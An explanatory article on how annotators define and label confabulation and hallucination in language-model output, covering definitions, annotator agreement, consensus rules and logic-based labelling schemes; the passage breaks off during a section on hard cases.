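# Human labelling of confabulation in AI-generated text: definitions, annotator agreement and three-annotator consensus

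## How a text comes to be labelled as a confabulation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce text that reads well but is false. Researchers mostly call this hallucination. Some prefer confabulation, a term from clinical psychology for plausible fabricated content, and use it either for every hallucination or for a narrower class. To learn how often a model does this, people called annotators have to read its output and label what is wrong, following written guidelines. Their combined labels form a dataset that other researchers treat as the truth about those texts.

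Labelling text by hand is older than language models. Computational linguists have worked with hand-labelled text for decades. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, recounts how they have worried since the mid-1990s about labels that depend on judgement. Deciding whether a sentence is made up leaves more room for opinion than deciding whether a word is a noun, which leaves little.

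### What the labels are for

The most direct use of these labels is to score models. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a contest in which research teams work on the same data, two annotators compared the responses of 17 language models with verified answers and supporting evidence. Counting the labels gives a hallucination rate for each model, but that rate depends on the definition. Under these guidelines, an unsupported claim that the model presents as fact is a hallucination, while a wrong answer given with hesitation or an "I don't know" is only an error. A model that hedges its mistakes therefore gets a lower hallucination rate than one that states the same mistakes as fact.

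Researchers also need labels to test detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a text contains a hallucination. They compare a detector's estimates with labels from another source. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual shortcut, in which a language model answers questions from an existing quiz dataset and an automatic rule labels each answer by comparing it with the short answer supplied with the question. The rules differ between research groups. Some accept an answer if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order, is above 0.3, while others require more than 0.5.

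Neither threshold would catch an error in the name of one molecule. Replacing DNA with RNA in the sentence "The cell separates the two strands of its DNA and copies each one" makes it false, but the two versions share 12 of their 13 words. This gives a score of about 0.92, so the rule labels the false version correct. To test how reliable automatic labels are, Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers and compared the two sets of labels.

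Researchers also use labels to train detectors. The detector in *LEMON* (2026) works on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model divides text into. For three of the six models in the study, the researchers took their labels from RAGTruth, a published corpus in which annotators had marked the passages that a source did not support. They counted a token as incorrect if any of its characters fell inside a marked passage, so where an annotator's mark begins and ends determines which words the detector learns to flag.

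For the other three models, *LEMON* used another language model to do the marking, which is much cheaper. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 64 human evaluations of hallucination, points out that a language model acting as judge still needs human validation on each new dataset or task, and that developers need human labels to build better automatic measures. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) recruited people to check its training labels. They rated a sample from 1 to 5, once for whether the marked passages contained errors and once for whether the marks covered the major errors.

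### One answer, three readers

Suppose a user asks how a cell copies its genes before it divides, and a model answers:

> Before a cell divides, an enzyme called helicase unzips the double helix of your RNA, and the cell copies each strand.

This sentence is almost right. Human cells keep their genes in DNA, which has a double helix. RNA is a related molecule that cells make from DNA, mostly as a single strand. The sentence is an illustration, but the swap of "your DNA" for "your RNA" comes from Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025), in *ReFACT*, a standard test set, or benchmark, of scientific confabulations. They had a language model plant such errors in answers that people had written on a science forum. The error is a good example because the text around it is correct and a hurried reader will miss it.

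The organisers write guidelines before anyone reads the answer. The guidelines must define what counts as an error and name a reference for annotators to check the text against. The reference can be a source document, an image, a known answer or facts about the world. In this example, it is the thirteen-word sentence about DNA above.

In the workflow of Valjakka and colleagues, the annotator reads the question, picks out the specific, checkable claims in the answer (such as names, dates, numbers and places), and only then reads the reference. The annotator checks whether the reference contradicts each claim and, if the reference does not settle the matter, looks for outside evidence, for instance on Wikipedia. If any claim proves false, the whole answer is labelled a hallucination, even if its main point is correct. For example, if the question asks for the capital of France, "Paris, founded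 in 1887" is a hallucination, but "I am not sure" is not, because it contains no false claim.

An annotator might find four claims in the answer about cells: that copying comes before division, that the enzyme is helicase, that the double helix consists of RNA, and that the cell copies both strands. The claim about RNA does not match the reference.

Three people now go through these steps separately. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, explains that when annotators work alone, their agreement has to come from a shared understanding of the guidelines, whereas it may otherwise come from discussing the case. The guidelines must be in writing so that the process relies on knowledge that other people can pick up. Artstein also wants researchers to know which population their annotators come from, because people bring assumptions to the task before they read any instructions. For example,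 a biology student and someone who last thought about cells at school may follow the same instructions and interpret the RNA answer differently.

In many projects, annotators judge only the text as a whole. Of the 64 evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, 28 had annotators sort texts into categories, and 12 had them mark spans, which are continuous stretches of characters or words that an annotator marks as wrong. For example, Anna might mark "RNA" in a text where Ben marks "the double helix of your RNA". Carla might mark nothing in the same text because she remembers that RNA has something to do with genes and finds nothing odd.

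Anna and Ben found the same mistake but disagree about five words, which is a common kind of difference. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes annotators who respond to the same error by highlighting the head noun, the full noun phrase or the entire sentence. Carla, unlike both of them, found no mistake. Separating these two kinds of disagreement requires comparing the three sheets at two levels. On the answer as a whole, two of the three annotators report an error. At the level of words, two annotators marked "RNA" and one marked each of the five words before it.

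The last step turns the three sheets into a gold label, the single label that the dataset treats as correct. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) spells out the assumption behind it, which is that each item has one true label. There are several ways of getting there, and they do not all lead to the same place:

- In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a contest in hallucination detection, the organisers let the majority decide. By that rule the answer is a confabulation, and a word-by-word majority leaves "RNA" as the gold span.
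- The dataset that Liu and colleagues worked with keeps the majority label and adds a soft label, the share of annotators who marked each token. "RNA" gets 0.67 and the five words before it get 0.33 each.
- For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), two native speakers of each language labelled the texts independently and then went through their disagreements together until they settled on a label. This is a form of adjudication. Carla would probably give way as soon as somebody mentioned DNA.
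- A consensus filter keeps an item only if the annotators agree on it. If it requires all three to agree, the answer drops out of the dataset.

The model's sentence is equally wrong in all four cases, but the choice among them matters a good deal for a detector. If the project had adopted Ben's span as the gold label and converted it to tokens as *LEMON* did, the detector would learn to treat "double helix" as an error.

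### Agreement with the source, agreement with the world

"Helicase" is harder to label than "RNA". The claim is true, since helicase is the enzyme that separates the strands, but the reference does not mention it, so it is unclear whether an annotator should mark it.

That depends on what the label is supposed to measure. Faithfulness is the agreement of a text with the source it was given, whether or not the source is true. Factuality is its agreement with the facts of the world. Valjakka and colleagues give each criterion an exact form. Write *R* for the reference and *c* for a claim in the answer:

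- By the faithfulness criterion, the answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support (*R* ⊭ *c*).
- By the factuality criterion, the answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference contradicts (*R* ⊨ ¬*c*), or at least one that is specific, checkable and false.

The two criteria disagree only when an answer adds something true that the reference does not support. The thirteen-word reference neither supports nor contradicts the claim about helicase. If RNA were corrected to DNA in the model's answer, the whole answer would be true, but it would still be a hallucination by the faithfulness criterion because of the one extra word. With the RNA error in place, the two criteria give the same verdict, as they do on a bare correct answer or on a wrong one such as "Lyon" for the capital of France.

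The right criterion depends on the purpose. Someone who asks for a summary of a medical report wants nothing in it that is not in the report, so faithfulness is the natural standard. Someone who asks an open question wants a true answer and will not mind a correct detail that the test's author left out. Results can mislead when the labels measure one criterion and the person using them assumes the other. For example, a detector that looks for falsehoods, tested against faithfulness labels, is marked wrong each time it correctly accepts a true detail such as "helicase", so its low score reflects the choice of labels more than the quality of the detector.

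The factuality criterion can also mislabel text, because it judges an answer against a reference that may be wrong. If the reference were wrongly "RNA", the correct answer "DNA" would contradict it and count as a hallucination. Wang and colleagues avoid relying on a single short answer by using scientific consensus as the standard, so their annotators need to know what that consensus is. They define "scientific confabulation" as fluent, plausible text that is factually incorrect, which is a factuality criterion.

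### Agreement among annotators and correct labels

Reliability means that annotators agree with each other, so that a repeat of the work would produce much the same labels. Validity means that the labels are right. Artstein and Poesio warn that good agreement cannot guarantee validity, because two witnesses of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. The RNA answer shows how the two can come apart:

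- Agreement without a correct label: Anna, Ben and Carla all overlook "RNA" and pass the answer as true.
- A correct label without agreement: Anna and Ben catch the error, Carla misses it, and the majority label is right.

The split vote produced the correct label, but this does not show that the procedure is sound. If two annotators had judged the text as Carla did, the vote would have gone the other way. Artstein treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for correct annotations. If a process does not give consistent results, the results cannot be expected to be correct. He explains that researchers would prefer to check the labels against an answer key, but they measure agreement instead because the annotators are still creating that key.

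Confabulation is in some ways easier to label than other categories, because annotators can check many errors against an outside source. Anna and Carla, for example, could settle their dispute with a biology textbook. But no textbook can show whether a hedged mistake or a mild exaggeration counts as confabulation. When annotators split over a case like that, all three may have read carefully and know the facts, and the definition may be the cause of the disagreement.

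Anyone who relies on such a dataset needs to know whether people can define confabulation and detect it consistently, and what happens to their disagreements under a three-annotator consensus rule. The second question matters because the rule that corrects Carla's slip can also remove a case on which informed people differ. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that telling subtle confabulations from facts in their benchmark is inherently subjective, so they used a three-way consensus protocol that prioritised high agreement over dataset size.

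## What confabulation means, and which parts of the meaning a reader can check

Confabulation was a medical term long before anyone applied it to software. Korsakoff first described it in patients with memory loss in 1889, and according to Psychiatric Times, writers have defined it inconsistently ever since. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, compares several definitions and finds that most require the patient to say something false without intending to deceive. Narrow definitions cover only memories. Under Dalla Barba's, a patient confabulates by recalling an episode that never happened or that belongs to another time or place. A broader definition, from Örulv and Hydén, covers any false statement about the world or oneself that has a pathological cause, as long as the speaker is not lying. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, gives the example of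 Henry, a patient with brain damage who said he had been married for four months when it had been 30 years. When someone asked how he could already have four children, he said he had adopted them, and he believed this although they were his natural children.

Most confabulations sound normal. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) reports studies in which less than 5% were bizarre or implausible. One patient waiting for a CT scan told the radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that the patient had problems too. The radiologist suspected nothing, although the friend did not exist.

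People who know a patient can rate how much the patient confabulates, but their ratings do not fully agree. *Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools*, a systematic review, covers a 20-question scale that caregivers fill in. It was used for patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often results from heavy drinking. The intraclass correlation between two caregivers' ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.79 for confabulations that patients volunteered and 0.50 for those that a question provoked. The caregivers knew each patient's diagnosis, which may have brought their ratings closer together. Patients' scores on two structured tests of confabulation had a correlation of only 0.11.

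### What researchers mean by it in language models

Researchers who apply the word to language models have kept different parts of the medical meaning. Wang and colleagues keep the requirement that a confabulation be false, and add that it must be plausible. One of their examples is the claim that mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, produce glucose through cellular respiration. The claim is false because respiration breaks glucose down, but it may sound right to someone who half remembers school biology. Their definition doesn't depend on intent, so the RNA error counts as a confabulation even though the researchers had a model plant it on purpose.

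Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, in *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, use a wider definition, in which a confabulation presents "unsupported, fabricated, or misleading information" as fact. The information need not be false. Three cognitive science students judged 359 of 608 responses (59%) to be confabulations, but the researchers had designed the prompts to provoke them, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models confabulate in ordinary use. The students also sorted the confabulations into eight types. Several of these, such as "false presupposition" and "authority appeal", seem to describe the trap in the question more than the fault in the answer. *Halluscoring 2026* defines hallucination in almost the same way as these researchers define confabulation.

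Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, also treat "confabulation" and "hallucination" as interchangeable. They use the first word in their title but define the second, as an answer that is fluent but either false or unsupported by the paper it was asked about. Their dataset holds more than 7,000 answers, in nine languages, to questions about papers in computational linguistics. Annotators gave each answer one label for factual errors and another for fluency. A false answer in broken language therefore counts as an error but not as a hallucination, which matters in Gujarati and Telugu, where the models' main problem was fluency. Only the person who wrote a question labelled the answers to it. That person knew exactly what the question meant, but the dataset cannot show whether a second reader would have chosen the same labels.

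Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, contrasts refusal, in which a model that lacks the answer to a question declines to give one, with confabulation, in which it gives a confident wrong answer. On the 784 questions of Kazei's test set, ConfabQA, the small model Qwen3-1.7B gave 235 correct answers, refused 147 times and was wrong 402 times. Qwen3-1.7B labelled its own answers, without human annotators, and Kazei compared its labels with those of two other models.

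In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the narrowest definition of confabulation, a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed (the number that determines a model's random choices). In their example, a model repeatedly asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The definition excludes common misconceptions that a model has learned and repeats every time, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies in pursuit of a reward. Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to put such different mechanisms under one name. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*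 keeps their definition and adds that confabulation happens because the model answers without enough knowledge.

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) defend confabulation, which they define as an impulse to turn the available information into a coherent story, even if that means inventing plausible details. They argue that people use stories in the same way to make sense of things. To test the link between hallucination and storytelling, they took three datasets with hallucination labels and used a classifier to score how much each text resembled a story, from 0 to 1. Hallucinated texts scored higher on average than truthful ones in all three: 0.620 against 0.518 in FaithDial, 0.658 against 0.561 in BEGIN, and 0.655 against 0.638 in HaluEval.

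This is weak evidence about language models because people wrote the original FaithDial responses and BEGIN mixes human and machine text. HaluEval is the only one of the three datasets in which a language model wrote all the hallucinated texts, and it has the smallest gap. Sui and colleagues also found that story-like texts were more coherent, but the narrative score accounted for almost none of the variation in coherence (a pseudo-R² of 0.004). Since they reused the datasets' hallucination labels, their results cannot show that confabulation is a separate category that annotators could label.

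### What an annotator can see in one text

The definitions draw on six main components, and someone with a single text in hand can check only some of them.

| Component | Who requires it | What the annotator needs | Can one text show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity | Most clinical definitions; Wang and colleagues; Kazei; Farquhar and colleagues | The facts | Yes, with a reference |
| Lack of support | Česnik and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues, as an alternative to falsity | The source | Yes, with the source |
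| Plausibility | Wang and colleagues | An idea of what other readers know | Only as it strikes this annotator |
| Confident presentation | Česnik and colleagues; Kazei | The wording | Yes |
| Arbitrariness | Farquhar and colleagues | Other answers to the same question | No |
| Absence of intent | Most clinical definitions | Knowledge of how the text came about | No |

Readers can rarely tell from the words alone even whether a statement is false. Dalla Barba and La Corte quote two patients on how their illnesses began. One had such a sore throat that she could not go to school, and her mother called the doctor. The other woke up with a strong headache and started throwing up. Both accounts sound true until the reader learns that the first patient is 67 years old. An annotator without a reference is much like a reader who does not know her age. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The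 System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, point out that the usual categories of hallucination all describe a relationship between the output and a reference.

Support is harder to judge than it looks because the word has two meanings. Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation as a claim that does not rest on the relevant evidence, and illustrates this with an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson. People chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they mentioned qualities such as softness or colour and left out the position. Under this definition, the fault in their explanation is how they arrived at it. An annotator who compares a model's answer with a document checks only whether the document backs the claim, and so will mark a guess as supported if the document happens to agree with it.

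Plausibility depends on who is reading. Wang and colleagues describe confabulations as plausible to non-experts and add that it often takes an expert to detect them. The annotator therefore needs enough biology to see that the claim about mitochondria is false, and must then imagine how it looks to someone who knows less. A biologist's own reaction is a poor guide to this because the claim may seem absurd to them. Someone without the biology can report that the claim sounds convincing but cannot tell that it is false. A project that wants to check both conditions could ask biologists whether the claim is false and non-experts whether it sounds convincing.

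Confident presentation is easier to check, because a reader can see hedges such as "I think" or "possibly" in the text. Readers also seem to judge presentation separately from accuracy. When Müller and colleagues had 193 people rate chatbots on a scale from −1 to +1, the average was 0.34 for factual accuracy and 0.09 for avoiding deceptive presentation. These ratings are impressions, since nobody checked whether the answers were true.

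Confident wording is also different from the probability that a model assigns to its words. Kazei found an average probability per token of about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for incorrect ones, but the two groups overlapped so much that the average was of little use for telling them apart. Refusals also scored high, which shows that a model can assign high probability to a fluent statement of ignorance.

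### Repeated answers and inner states

To find arbitrary answers, Farquhar and colleagues put the same question to a model ten times. A program sorts the answers into groups by meaning, placing two answers together if each implies the other. It then calculates the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups. In its simplest form, if a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is

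*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

If the model answers G12C seven times and G12D three times, the entropy is about 0.61. If it answers G12D all ten times, the entropy is 0, although every answer is wrong. An annotator who sees one "G12D" answer will label it false in either case. By the definition of Farquhar and colleagues, it is a confabulation only in the first case, and the annotator cannot tell which case it is by reading the answer.

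Comparing repeated answers does not always identify confabulation correctly either. In one example, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. In tests, semantic entropy predicted incorrect answers with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But incorrect answers include the consistent errors that Farquhar and colleagues exclude from confabulation, so the score does not measure exactly how well semantic entropy detects confabulation as they define it.

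A reader cannot tell from ConfabQA whether a model's answers are arbitrary, because Kazei had the models always choose the most probable next token, so repeating a question gives the same answer. Random sampling might have changed some of the 402 wrong answers.

Several definitions also refer to something inside the model. Kazei describes confabulation as a reconstruction that the model "does not recognize as wrong". The clinical condition about intent and Farquhar and colleagues' exclusion of lies are similar. A reader may not be able to check these parts from the text alone, because a lie and an honest mistake can have exactly the same wording.

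Researchers with access to a model can look for evidence beyond the text. Kazei trained probes, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal numerical state just before it starts to answer. On Qwen3-1.7B, they distinguished refusals from wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best prediction from features of the question alone. Without that comparison, a probe might seem to detect self-knowledge when it was only detecting that the question mentions a recent year. For predicting whether an answer would be correct, the gain on ConfabQA was about 3 points or less. For another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the gains were 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions. Internal states can thus help to predict errors in some models, but this falls far short of showing what a model recognises, and annotators do not see those states.

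### Three cases that divide the definitions

The claim about helicase is true, but the thirteen-word reference does not contain it. Under the definitions used by Wang and colleagues, Kazei, and Farquhar and colleagues, it is not a confabulation, because a true statement cannot be one. For Česnik and colleagues it can be one, if "unsupported" means that the reference does not mention it. In the dataset of Sinha and colleagues, the claim could be labelled either way, because their definition includes claims that the paper does not support, but the label records whether the answer contains factual errors. An annotator who knew the claim was true would have good reason to answer no.

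Suppose a model writes, "I think the double helix is RNA, but I may be wrong." Sinha and colleagues would count this as confabulation because it is fluent and false, and Wang and colleagues' definition doesn't exclude it if it is plausible. Under Česnik and colleagues' definition it should not count, because the model does not present the error as fact. A clinician might also hesitate to call it confabulation, since *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes patients who confabulate as having a strong feeling of being right. In ConfabQA, Kazei defines confabulations as confident, but the judge could only label answers as correct, refusal or wrong, so a hedged mistake has no category of its own. Farquhar and colleagues classify the answer by whether it changes when someone asks again, regardless of the hedge.

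Müller and colleagues object to labels that don't record whether a model hedged. Under the usual categories, a cautious error that a user notices and discounts gets the same label as a confident error that the user acts on. Their objection is a good one if the labels are meant to measure harm to users, but a count of how often a model states falsehoods should include hedged errors.

The lucky correct guess is the hardest of the three, and philosophers of memory have thought about it most. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, argues that the definition should not require falsity, because the same confabulatory process can produce true or false memories. Bernecker imagines a hypochondriac who seems to remember having had thyroid cancer, with little or no evidence for it. He did have thyroid cancer, but no doctor ever detected it. Bernecker counts his memory as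 a confabulation even though it is true by luck.

They disagree about what should replace falsity. Michaelian uses the reliability of the process that produced the memory, while Bernecker asks whether the right causal link connects the memory to the past. Bernecker also rejects the view, close to Bortolotti's, that poor grounding defines confabulation, because he thinks some confabulations are well grounded and some real memories are not. The patient's words do not show whether any of these features is present.

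Most work on language models does not count a lucky guess as a confabulation. Kazei notes that some of the answers a model gives without knowing happen to be correct, and counts only the rest as confabulations. If a model wavers between G12C and G12D, and G12C is right, an annotator who sees only "G12C" sees a correct answer. Semantic entropy would flag the question as risky, but Farquhar and colleagues also require a confabulation to be wrong.

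Hallucination rates therefore depend partly on how easy the questions are to guess. A model that guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions will be right about 50 times, so annotators will find about 50 confabulations, even though the model guessed every time. With four options per question, they would find about 75. Measuring how often a model guesses requires evidence beyond the labels.

### The dispute over the words

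One argument for "confabulation" is that "hallucination" suggests a false perception, and a model that names the wrong winner of an Academy Award has not misperceived anything. Sui and colleagues collect further arguments, including that "confabulation" is more neutral, and so more considerate towards people with mental illness, and that healthy people also invent details without meaning to deceive. In their account, the word also implies a lack of malicious intent, so the output should not be thought of as a fabrication. Česnik and colleagues, however, include "fabricated" in their definition.

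But Sui and colleagues also concede that both terms are analogies from psychiatry that treat software as if it were a person. Hallucination wrongly implies that a model perceives. Confabulation, taken literally, implies that it has a past to remember and sincerely believes its own story. Müller and colleagues summarise an argument by Hicks and colleagues that hallucination misdescribes the failure because a model is indifferent to the truth. If that is right, confabulation is no better a term, because Henry was trying to describe his own life even though he got it wrong.

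Farquhar and colleagues agree that such metaphors need care. They keep the word hallucination because they think its wide adoption reflects a real phenomenon, and they use confabulation to name one part of it more precisely. This works as long as other researchers use the word in the same way, but they do not. Müller and colleagues report that Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for definitions of hallucination and found no consistent usage. Venkit and colleagues examined 103 publications and surveyed 171 practitioners, and found a gap between how researchers define the term and what users experience.

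Annotators bring their own idea of what either word means. A psychology student may think of Henry, and a programmer may think of any wrong answer. It is probably safer to leave both words out of the instructions and ask whether a given claim is false, or whether the source supports it.

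## Turning a definition into instructions annotators can follow

Asking whether a source supports a claim is simpler than asking whether the claim is a confabulation. An annotator still has to know what counts as the source and how closely it must match the claim. Schmidtová and colleagues found that published definitions of hallucination differ along three axes, and anyone who writes guidelines has to make a choice on each:

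- The grounding criterion is what annotators check the text against. It can be the input that the model received, knowledge of the world, or the rest of the model's own text, which should not contradict itself.
- The verifiability standard is the point at which a claim fails the check. Annotators may mark only claims that the reference contradicts, or they may also mark claims that they cannot verify from it.
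- The granularity is how finely annotators divide errors. Some only record whether a text contains a hallucination, while others sort each one by type or severity.

Some combinations of these choices can make annotators pass false claims or mark true ones. If the reference is the thirteen-word sentence about DNA, annotators who mark only contradictions would have to pass a claim that a chemist discovered helicase in 1850. The date is more than a century too early, but the reference does not mention the discovery. Annotators who mark everything unsupported would catch the false date, but they would also mark the true claim about helicase. To tell the two claims apart, they need a wider reference, such as a textbook, and more time for each answer.

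Researchers often describe the verifiability standard using two terms from a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

### How 64 evaluations defined hallucination

To find out what researchers choose in practice, Schmidtová and colleagues searched 12,418 papers published from 2019 to 2024 at seven conferences and in two journals of computational linguistics. Of these, 731 mentioned both hallucination (or confabulation) and human evaluation. The team ranked these papers by how often the terms occurred, reviewed the top 150 and kept 61, which described 64 evaluations. Nearly half of the evaluations (31) concerned summaries.

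Five evaluations had no definition of hallucination. In most of the others, annotators compared the text with the model's input. Only seven evaluations used outside knowledge, and in 11 it was unclear what the annotators had checked the text against. Comparing with the input was common partly because summaries and translations have an obvious source text. Question answering often has no such text, and evaluations of it varied most in their choice of reference.

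The verifiability standard was generally vague. On granularity, 24 papers treated hallucination as a single category, 20 used several types, 12 used a yes-or-no label and 11 were unclear. (These counts add up to 67, three more than the number of evaluations.)

One definition the survey quotes is a scoring rule. A text gets 0 if it contains "no stuff that is not factual" and 1 "even if there is one stuff that is not correct" or if it is gibberish. The rule doesn't specify what to check the text against, so two annotators could use different references. It also gives gibberish the same score as a fluent falsehood, although only the falsehood is likely to fool anyone.

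Another definition, from a medical project, covers missing or incorrect information that could lead to errors in treatment after a patient leaves hospital. This is much more useful to annotators because it gives the purpose of the check. However, it includes omissions, so a text with no false statements could be labelled a hallucination. A rate measured this way is not comparable with one from a project that counts only what the model added.

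Guidelines were available for 46 of the 64 evaluations, but only six gave examples. A good example can settle a question that the definition leaves open. The survey counts only what researchers reported, so some annotators may have seen examples that never appeared in a paper. Reporting was incomplete even at conferences whose checklist asks authors for the full text of their instructions, where 14 of 47 papers did not provide guidelines.

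Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that researchers use an existing definition where they can, state their choice on all three axes, include concrete examples and try out any new definition on annotators first. Their survey was also a labelling project. One author read each paper, and two authors later rechecked all the entries, but they did not measure how well they agreed.

### A definition from logic

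Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, argues that researchers have not properly defined hallucination even for a very simple task, in which a program turns a few items of data into a sentence. In his example, the data describe a cheap Italian restaurant, and a perfect output would be "an affordable Italian restaurant".

Van Deemter tests three existing analyses on imperfect outputs. Dušek and Kasner define hallucination as output that does not follow from the input, and omission as input that does not follow from the output. By these definitions, "a veggie restaurant" and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" have the same two faults, although the first might be true of the place and the second contradicts the data. Ji and colleagues' terms separate those two outputs. But under their terms, "a veggie restaurant" and "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" are both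 extrinsic hallucinations, although the first loses the original information and the second keeps all of it. Thomson and Reiter sort errors by form, such as wrong numbers, names and words. Van Deemter finds that this scheme can be hard to apply even to these short examples, because "veggie" could be a wrong word or something that nobody can check.

Van Deemter's own proposal combines the first two analyses. If *D* is the data and *T* is the text, *D* ⊨ *T* means that the text follows from the data, so it is true whenever the data are. Checking whether the text follows from the data and whether the data follow from the text gives four combinations. He splits one of them according to whether the data and the text can both be true.

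| Category | *D* ⊨ *T*? | *T* ⊨ *D*? | Data: Italian, cheap | Data: above 22 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | Yes | Yes | "an affordable Italian restaurant" | "above 22" |
| Too weak | Yes | No | "an Italian restaurant" | "above 21" |
| Too strong | No | Yes | "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | "above 23" |
| Independent | No | No, but both can be true | "a veggie restaurant" | "below 25" |
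| Contradictory | No | No, and both cannot be true | "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | "below 22" |

The definition also covers tautologies and contradictions. "Italian or not" is too weak because it is true of every restaurant and so follows from any data. "A veggie steak restaurant" is too strong because it contradicts itself, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

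The scheme gives annotators sharper questions than "Is this a hallucination?", and it separates errors that matter differently to a reader. A tourist who reads only "an Italian restaurant" doesn't learn that it is cheap, while one who reads "Norwegian" expects the wrong food. Annotators still have to use some judgement. "Norwegian" contradicts "Italian" only if a restaurant has a single cuisine, and the annotator has to supply that rule because the data do not include it. Automatic measures of faithfulness also have limited reliability, especially for inferences, according to Onderková and Dušek's *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*.

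Van Deemter acknowledges several limits in his proposal. It is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 °C, because "warm" is vague. The phrase "wall-to-wall sunshine" in a weather report would look like a hallucination to an annotator who took it literally, because the data contain nothing about walls. The scheme also doesn't account for relevance, so "The cat is on the mat" falls into the same category as "a veggie restaurant". Nor does it measure how much damage an error does, which would matter to a doctor reading treatment advice.

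Likely inferences are harder to deal with. In a pilot study, van Deemter's group asked experts to apply the scheme to advertisements, some of which included information that was not in the data but was very probable given it. He leaves open whether this is hallucination. Other advertisements added remarks such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere". The group encouraged annotators to ignore these, because a customer who complained would find it difficult to prove them false in court. This ruling is practical, but van Deemter acknowledges that it tests whether the text is true instead of whether it follows from the data.

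The scheme works in full only if the text is supposed to express everything in the input. A summary should follow from its source, but not the reverse, because a summary leaves things out. When someone asks a chatbot an open question, the answer has hardly any input to follow from. Annotators then have to judge whether the answer is true and informative enough, and van Deemter doubts that they can always do this objectively, for instance when the answer is a political essay.

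### Putting the logic in front of annotators

Calò, Mahamood, Gatt and van Deemter presented a test of a logic-based scheme at the 2026 Joint Conference on Lexical and Computational Semantics. Calò's doctoral thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (2026), describes the first application of such a scheme to real data, with people and language models as annotators. Calò concludes that applying the scheme was "feasible, but not straightforward". People reached only low to modest accuracy, depending on the kind of data, while the models showed potential for the task.

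This result suggests that a precise definition may not be enough, because people can misjudge whether one statement follows from another even when the question is well defined. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on another dataset, cites the study by Calò and colleagues as evidence that gaps in expertise explain some of the disagreement among annotators. If so, training might help more than rewriting the definition again. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, puts more weight on the definition and argues that it has to accommodate the messiness of real texts if researchers care about how users read them.

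SHROOM, the hallucination-detection contest that settled its labels by majority vote, used a simpler version of the logic. In *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 outputs from programs that translated sentences, paraphrased them or defined words. Annotators saw each output beside a reference and answered yes or no to one question: "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?"

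This question covers only one direction of van Deemter's scheme, whether the output can be inferred from the reference. Annotators should answer yes if the output is well matched or too weak, and no if it is too strong, independent or contradictory. They therefore did not have to look for omissions or decide how serious an error was. Mickus and colleagues reasoned that if a reader cannot infer the output from the reference, the model must have added something. They left out tasks such as summarisation, in which annotators can only compare the output with the source, because they considered such annotations unreliable.

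On the three axes, the reference is a given text, unverifiable claims count as errors, and the label has two values. Few guidelines are this clear, but some of the hardest cases still depend on how generously an annotator reads the word "supported" in the question.

### Rulings on hard cases

Suppose the reference is "my tie is the color of the sky" and the model writes "my tie is blue". Mickus and colleagues count this output as sound because a reader can infer it from the reference, and most people would probably agree. The inference fails by strict logic, since the sky can also be grey, black or pink, but readers take "the color of the sky" to mean its usual colour in daylight. In effect, the ruling replaces "must be true if the reference is true" with "an ordinary reader would conclude this", and ordinary readers do not always draw the same conclusions.

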